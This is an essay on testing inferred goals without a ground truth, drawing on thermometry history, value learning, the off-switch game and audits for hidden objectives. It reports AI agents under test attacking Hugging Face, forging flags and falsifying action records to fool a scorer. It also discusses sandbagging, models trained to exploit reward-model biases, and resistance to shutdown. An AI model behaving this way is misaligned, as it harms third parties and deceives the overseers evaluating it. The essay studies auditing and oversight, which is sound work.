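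A model that behaves differently in tests may have learned during training to be careful with prompts that look like tests, so the difference doesn't show that it is hiding a goal. A model could also do badly on purpose if it expected that to be useful, so even a failed test can mislead an observer about what the model can do.

Wang and colleagues argue that awareness of being tested is less of a problem for their experiments, because the right choice isn't obvious and the model has to do the work it chooses. This is fairly convincing for the choice between converting 20 temperatures and converting 40. It is less convincing for obscene questions, which the models avoided most strongly, because a model that suspected a test could easily guess that its developers would approve of avoiding them.

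### Two motives for the same acts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test, which would be an obvious explanation.

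One reason is that the agents already had much of what they would have been stealing. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove success. Within hours of starting to share information, the agents had worked out how to generate flags without solving the tasks. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible to solve in the intended way, as a substantial share of the tasks were, so they had little to gain from looking for a legitimate solution.

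They did think they had something to gain from understanding the scorer. After reading a paper about the test, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and to fail them if they had cheated. METR believes that OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. If so, their efforts to fool the scorer make sense only in light of a false belief, as Romeo's behaviour does. An observer who assumed the agents knew there was no check would have found those efforts pointless and might have looked for some other goal to explain them.

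METR learned about these beliefs from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared equipment and passwords. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help other agents, and one researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included collaboration. An agent might therefore have joined because another agent asked it to, without caring much about the scorer.

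The transcripts also helped show whom the agents meant to deceive. Many agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which could have deceived the scorer, the people running the test, or both. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying records was always about fooling the scorer. Greenblatt adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A log of their actions alone could hardly have separated these motives, since a false record looks the same whoever it is meant for.

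Written reasoning is also behaviour, and an agent could write reasons other than its real ones. But the agents that worked hard to disguise their actions didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, and at least one wondered whether anybody was recording its thoughts. That makes the reasoning more credible than a statement prepared for investigators. Smith and colleagues also think researchers can rely on written reasoning to label the behaviour of current models, though perhaps not of future ones.

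A more serious weakness is that METR could not read all the transcripts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The same model accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and worry that its summaries were too charitable. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained falsified records of commands, although the ones METR found were small and obvious experiments.

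METR's explanation is still the better one, because it fits what the agents had, what they expected and what they wrote, while the explanation that they wanted to steal the answers fits only the attack itself. But the motive METR identified depends on the agents' knowledge that something was scoring them. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced this behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

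## Testing an inferred goal without a ground truth

METR could compare explanations of the agents' attack, but it had no record of the agents' real motive to check the better explanation against. Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature.

### Thermometers without a true temperature

Suppose we mark a thermometer at 0 in freezing water and at 100 in boiling water, then divide the space between evenly. Liquids expand differently, so when a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. To find out which is right, we would have to compare the height of the liquid with the true temperature, which we can't find without a thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes this problem in a 2004 book, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces many of the measurements.

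Even the boiling point was hard to determine. Jean-André De Luc, who published his research in 1772, removed the dissolved air from some water and found that it boiled steadily only in an oil bath at 140 °C. According to the NYU notes, he couldn't put a thermometer into this water without letting air back in.

De Luc tried to choose a liquid for thermometers by creating cases where he already knew the answer. He mixed hot and cold water in measured amounts and calculated the temperature each mixture should have. On his 80-degree scale, a mixture that should have been at 40 gave 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. He concluded that mercury was the right liquid for thermometers. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton denied this in 1808 and thought the mixtures were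 hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were colder.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test by asking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers failed. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to 340 °C, so Regnault used air. He still used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang argues that this was acceptable because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly mattered.

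Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer, but it couldn't show that the air thermometer gave the true temperature. A thermometer containing a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320 °C. If several types had passed the test but given different readings, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they suspect is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and use the new one to correct the old. The NYU notes give an example from Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids but found that the vessel warmed or cooled it. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the fluids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to that temperature and repeating the experiment. Suppose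 the mixture would be at 60 degrees without the vessel's effect, and the vessel pulls it a tenth of the way towards its own temperature. If the vessel starts at 50, successive readings will be 59, 59.9 and 59.99.

The readings approach 60 without anyone needing to know the answer in advance, but repetition helps here only because each error is a tenth of the previous one. An observer who discards the woman's every choice of coffee as a mistake can also repeat the procedure indefinitely, but will only become more convinced that she prefers tea.

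### Where the comparison fails

Scientists can also use iteration to improve measurements of people. Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that tests of smell face the same problems as thermometers, and that iteration deals with them in both cases. But measuring what someone wants differs in other ways.

Regnault rejected mercury thermometers because he assumed that a thing can't have two temperatures at once. Chang calls this the principle of single value, and holds that neither logic nor experience can justify it. The assumption seems safe for temperature but much less so for preferences. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, students chose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other. An observer who followed Regnault would conclude that at least one of these measures of preference was faulty, but the students may have had no single preference to measure.

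Measuring a preference can also create one. If we ask a woman whether she prefers tea or coffee, she may make up her mind on the spot, and a shorter question wouldn't prevent this. A cold thermometer also changes what it measures, by slightly cooling a cup of tea, but a physicist can calculate the change or use a smaller thermometer to reduce it.

Values, unlike temperatures, also have a normative side, since anyone who calls a person's choice a mistake is relying on some view of what she ought to have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science* reports the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's point that ethical considerations help determine whether a measure of well-being is valid. Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, compares temperature with quality of life and argues that scientists could standardise the meaning of temperature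 because they eventually had a theory of heat. Quality of life has no such fixed meaning, since people can always ask new questions about what it involves.

The blog post *Learning values, or defining them?* distinguishes facts that are already settled, even if nobody knows them, from facts that somebody's decision creates. There either is or isn't a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, although nobody has looked carefully enough to know. Argentina's 1986 World Cup win over England, however, depended on the referee allowing a goal that Diego Maradona had scored illegally with his hand. Some questions about what a person wants may likewise have no answer until somebody with the authority to decide has done so.

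### If there is nothing fixed to find

*Value Learning in the Absence of Ground Truth*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is no unchanging set of human values for a machine to learn. For example, it may usually be fine to leave a party early, but not your sister's bachelorette party. The post concludes that values are correct only locally, and that a machine should learn to pick the right one for each situation. The example doesn't establish this, because a single fixed reward function can score the two parties differently, just as a fixed preference can explain the choices of Sen's guest if we include his manners in the description.

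The post's other suggestion is more useful. Even if there is no correct answer to compare a machine's values with, we can ask whether its behaviour is improving and whether it remains open to changing its mind. The post applies these standards to three proposals.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests that people whose values change should combine the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose someone is deciding whether to save 15 per cent of her income or 10 per cent. Her future self values saving 15 per cent at 10 and saving 10 per cent at 4. Her present self values them at 6 and 9, and her past self at 3 and 7. If the three selves count equally, saving 10 per cent has the higher average, 6.7 to 6.3. If her future self counts for half and the others for a quarter each, saving 15 per cent has the higher average, 7.25 to 6. An observer who knew all her values at every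 age would still have to decide how much weight each self should get.

Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms consider two people who can't tell which of them wants the last cookie more. They propose that each person adjust their estimate of how much is at stake for the other until the two agree. The result is a convention that could have been different. The post objects that two people could also agree to rob a bank, and favours Abram Demski's proposal, in which AI systems repeatedly propose and judge their successors and can always go through another round of revision. But this process starts from people's own ranking of good and bad behaviour. We can't tell whether a machine's values have improved without some idea of which values are better, whereas Regnault could check whether two thermometers agreed without knowing the true temperature.

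### Predicting what people do next

An observer can test an inferred goal by fitting a reward function to part of the record and using it to predict the rest. If the reward function and choice model together give the woman a 5 per cent chance of taking coffee and she takes it half the time, at least one of them is wrong. But this test can't distinguish between the two rewards in the café example, because each step has the same probability under both, and it can't refute the reflex account of the tea drinker.

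Predicting what an agent will do after circumstances change is more informative. In the early 1970s, before the BART rail system was running, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues studied how people in the San Francisco area travelled to work. They estimated how commuters weighed time against cost and used this to predict how many would take the new trains. McFadden recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, that they predicted 6.3 per cent, the official forecast was 15 per cent, and the true figure was 6.2 per cent.

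This prediction could easily have been wrong, so its success is good evidence against models that fitted the old journeys equally well but implied that the trains would be much busier. However, it doesn't fully separate what commuters wanted from what they believed. Someone who hates walking to the station and someone who overestimates how long the walk takes will both keep driving. To tell them apart, we would need a change that affects only one of them, such as telling both how long the walk really takes.

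### Agreement between different methods

In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which works by measuring an electric current, and got −40.5 °C. According to the NYU notes, six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of this. Electric currents and the expansion of alcohol have little in common, so it would be odd for both methods to be wrong by the same amount.

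Chang doesn't conclude that such methods bring scientists closer to the truth, because nobody can compare the results with the truth. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, thinks this is too cautious. He points out that physicists have measured Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, in very different ways. Jean Perrin used Brownian motion, the jiggling of small particles in a fluid. Millikan calculated it from his measurements of the electron's charge, in which Brownian motion was only noise. They got similar values, and Isaac argues that such agreement is evidence of something stable in the world, even if some of the theories behind the measurements turn out to be false.

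Anyone studying a person's goals can compare her choices with what she says and with measurements of her brain. Each kind of evidence depends on different assumptions about how reliably she chooses, how honestly she answers or what her brain activity represents. If all three suggest that she avoids coffee to protect her sleep, a single mistake probably can't explain the agreement. If they conflict, at least one assumption is wrong or she has no single goal, but the conflict doesn't show which.

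Choices and statements can also both mislead about what someone values, because both come from the same person. A man who grew up believing that cultured people love opera may buy tickets every season and tell everyone he loves it, even though it bores him.

*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies a version of this problem with groups of raters. The paper models each rating as the true value plus the rater's bias and random noise. Adding raters averages out the noise but not a bias that most raters share. If eight in ten raters give flattering answers two extra points, the average for those answers will be 1.6 points too high, however many raters there are.

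One proposal is to check raters occasionally against something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a known fact or a strict safety rule. Each check multiplies a rater's weight by exp(−ηL), where L is the size of the rater's error and η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose η is 0.5 and there are ten raters, eight of whom are biased and always wrong by 2 points, while the other two are always right. The biased raters start with four times the combined weight of the other two, but after five checks they have only 4e⁻⁵, or about 0.03, times that of the other two.

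Ghasemi and Crowley prove that a machine using this method can learn the right behaviour even if 80 per cent of the raters are adversarial, provided that the truthful raters match the checks better on average. The method therefore still needs a little ground truth. It would fail if raters were accurate about everything the machine could check and biased about everything else. This seems quite likely with flattery, since it is easier to check whether an answer gets a date right than whether it praises someone too much.

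### Letting the person object

A machine can also act on its best guess and let the person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. They used what researchers now often call an "assistance game", in which a machine tries to serve a person whose reward function it doesn't know, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

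Suppose a robot is considering booking a flight for its owner. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the flight is worth 2 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −2. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot asks first, and she always knows the right answer, it books the flight only if it is worth 2 to her, so the expected value is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The robot therefore does better by letting her stop it. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, the expected value of asking falls to 1.2 − 2e, so the robot should still ask as long as it thinks she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time.

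Her answer can refute the robot's prediction that she would accept the flight. The robot may also learn more from her answer than from another record of her past choices, because she is reacting to its actual plan, which may include something her past choices never involved.

But her correction is only more behaviour to interpret. The reversed account of the tea drinker implies that she will stop the robot exactly when it is helping her. She may also approve a plan because she has misunderstood it, as the raters did when they thought the robot hand was holding the ball. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that a machine in an assistance game may have no reason to obey a shutdown instruction if it starts with mistaken assumptions about the person's reward or how she makes decisions.

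This objection shows that corrections aren't a ground truth, but people can still use one correction to improve another. If she cancels the flight because she thinks it leaves at dawn, the robot can show her the timetable and ask again. There is also a reason to obey her that doesn't depend on evidence. It's her trip, so we may think her decision should count even if she later regrets it, much as the referee's decision counted even though he was wrong about the goal.

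### Objectives that researchers planted

Researchers can test a method on a case with a known answer by simulating an agent whose reward function they wrote themselves, then checking how well the method recovers it. If the method fails even when its assumptions are true, it is unlikely to work on people. It may still fail on people after succeeding in simulation if they don't choose the way the simulated agent does.

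Language models allow a more realistic version of this test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever reward models would score highly, even if users wouldn't want it. They first trained it on invented documents that described odd biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also began exploiting others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general objective as well as the specific exploits it was trained on.

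Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. This suggests that access matters, though one failure is weak evidence because the teams may have differed in skill or luck. The training data was unusually helpful because it included documents about the biases the model had learned to exploit.

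Later researchers gave the auditor's job to AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that an agent found the same model's objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, and in 42 per cent when it could pool the findings of many investigations. In *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues extended the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Their agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read replies, so the advantage of looking inside a model is less clear than the four teams' results suggest. The agent also found behaviours more easily when models had learned them from invented documents than from demonstrations.

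That difference makes it hard to apply these success rates to goals that nobody planted. If the method of planting a behaviour affects how easily auditors find it, a goal that emerges by accident during ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than any planted one. Marks's teams also knew there was something to find. An auditor who expects a hidden objective may well report one in a model that has none, and with an ordinary model nobody would have a known answer to check the report against. Including some models without planted objectives in the tests would at least show how often auditors make such false reports, much as Chadwick's secret changes to the apparatus exposed the false reports in Pettersson's laboratory.

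### What would refute a claim about goals

Popper's approach to basic statements suggests that we can do without a ground-truth label. We can treat a claim about someone's goal as a conjecture, look for the test it is most likely to fail if it's false, and say beforehand what result would make us give it up.

Offering the woman decaffeinated coffee could test whether she avoids evening coffee to protect her sleep or because she dislikes drinking it. With β = 3, both accounts predict that she will choose tea over ordinary coffee on about eleven evenings out of twelve, so watching her for another month won't show which is right. An observer who believes the sleep account could offer her tea or decaffeinated coffee on five evenings, and promise to give up that account if she takes the coffee fewer than four times. The sleep account has a 98 per cent chance of passing this test if it is true,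 but only about one chance in 4,500 if the rival account is true.

As Duhem's argument implies, the test also depends on the value of β and on her believing that the coffee is decaffeinated. The observer should find out before the first evening whether she believes this. Otherwise, they could explain away a failed test by deciding afterwards that she must have distrusted the label.

We can also test whether someone has a goal at all. If a woman walks along the high street every morning because she wants to reach a café, she should take another street when workmen close the usual one, and stay at home if she learns the café is shut. If she does neither, she is probably walking out of habit or for some other reason.

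A similar experiment in a simulated copy of the network could test METR's conclusion about the hacking agents. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, they should attack much less often when they already have its code. Convincing them that the target holds no answers should reduce the attacks by less. If they attacked just as often when they had the code, that would count against METR's explanation, unless they had recognised the simulation or doubted that the code was real.

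The reversed accounts, in which the woman and the agents always pursue the opposite of what they want, predict exactly the same behaviour as the ordinary ones, so none of these tests can refute them. Popper thought we could still criticise an irrefutable theory by asking whether it solves the problems it was meant to solve. The reversed account explains nothing about the woman's evenings that the ordinary account doesn't. A host who believed it would have to bring her whatever she refused and ignore her complaints, and most of us would object to that without needing more evidence about what she drinks.
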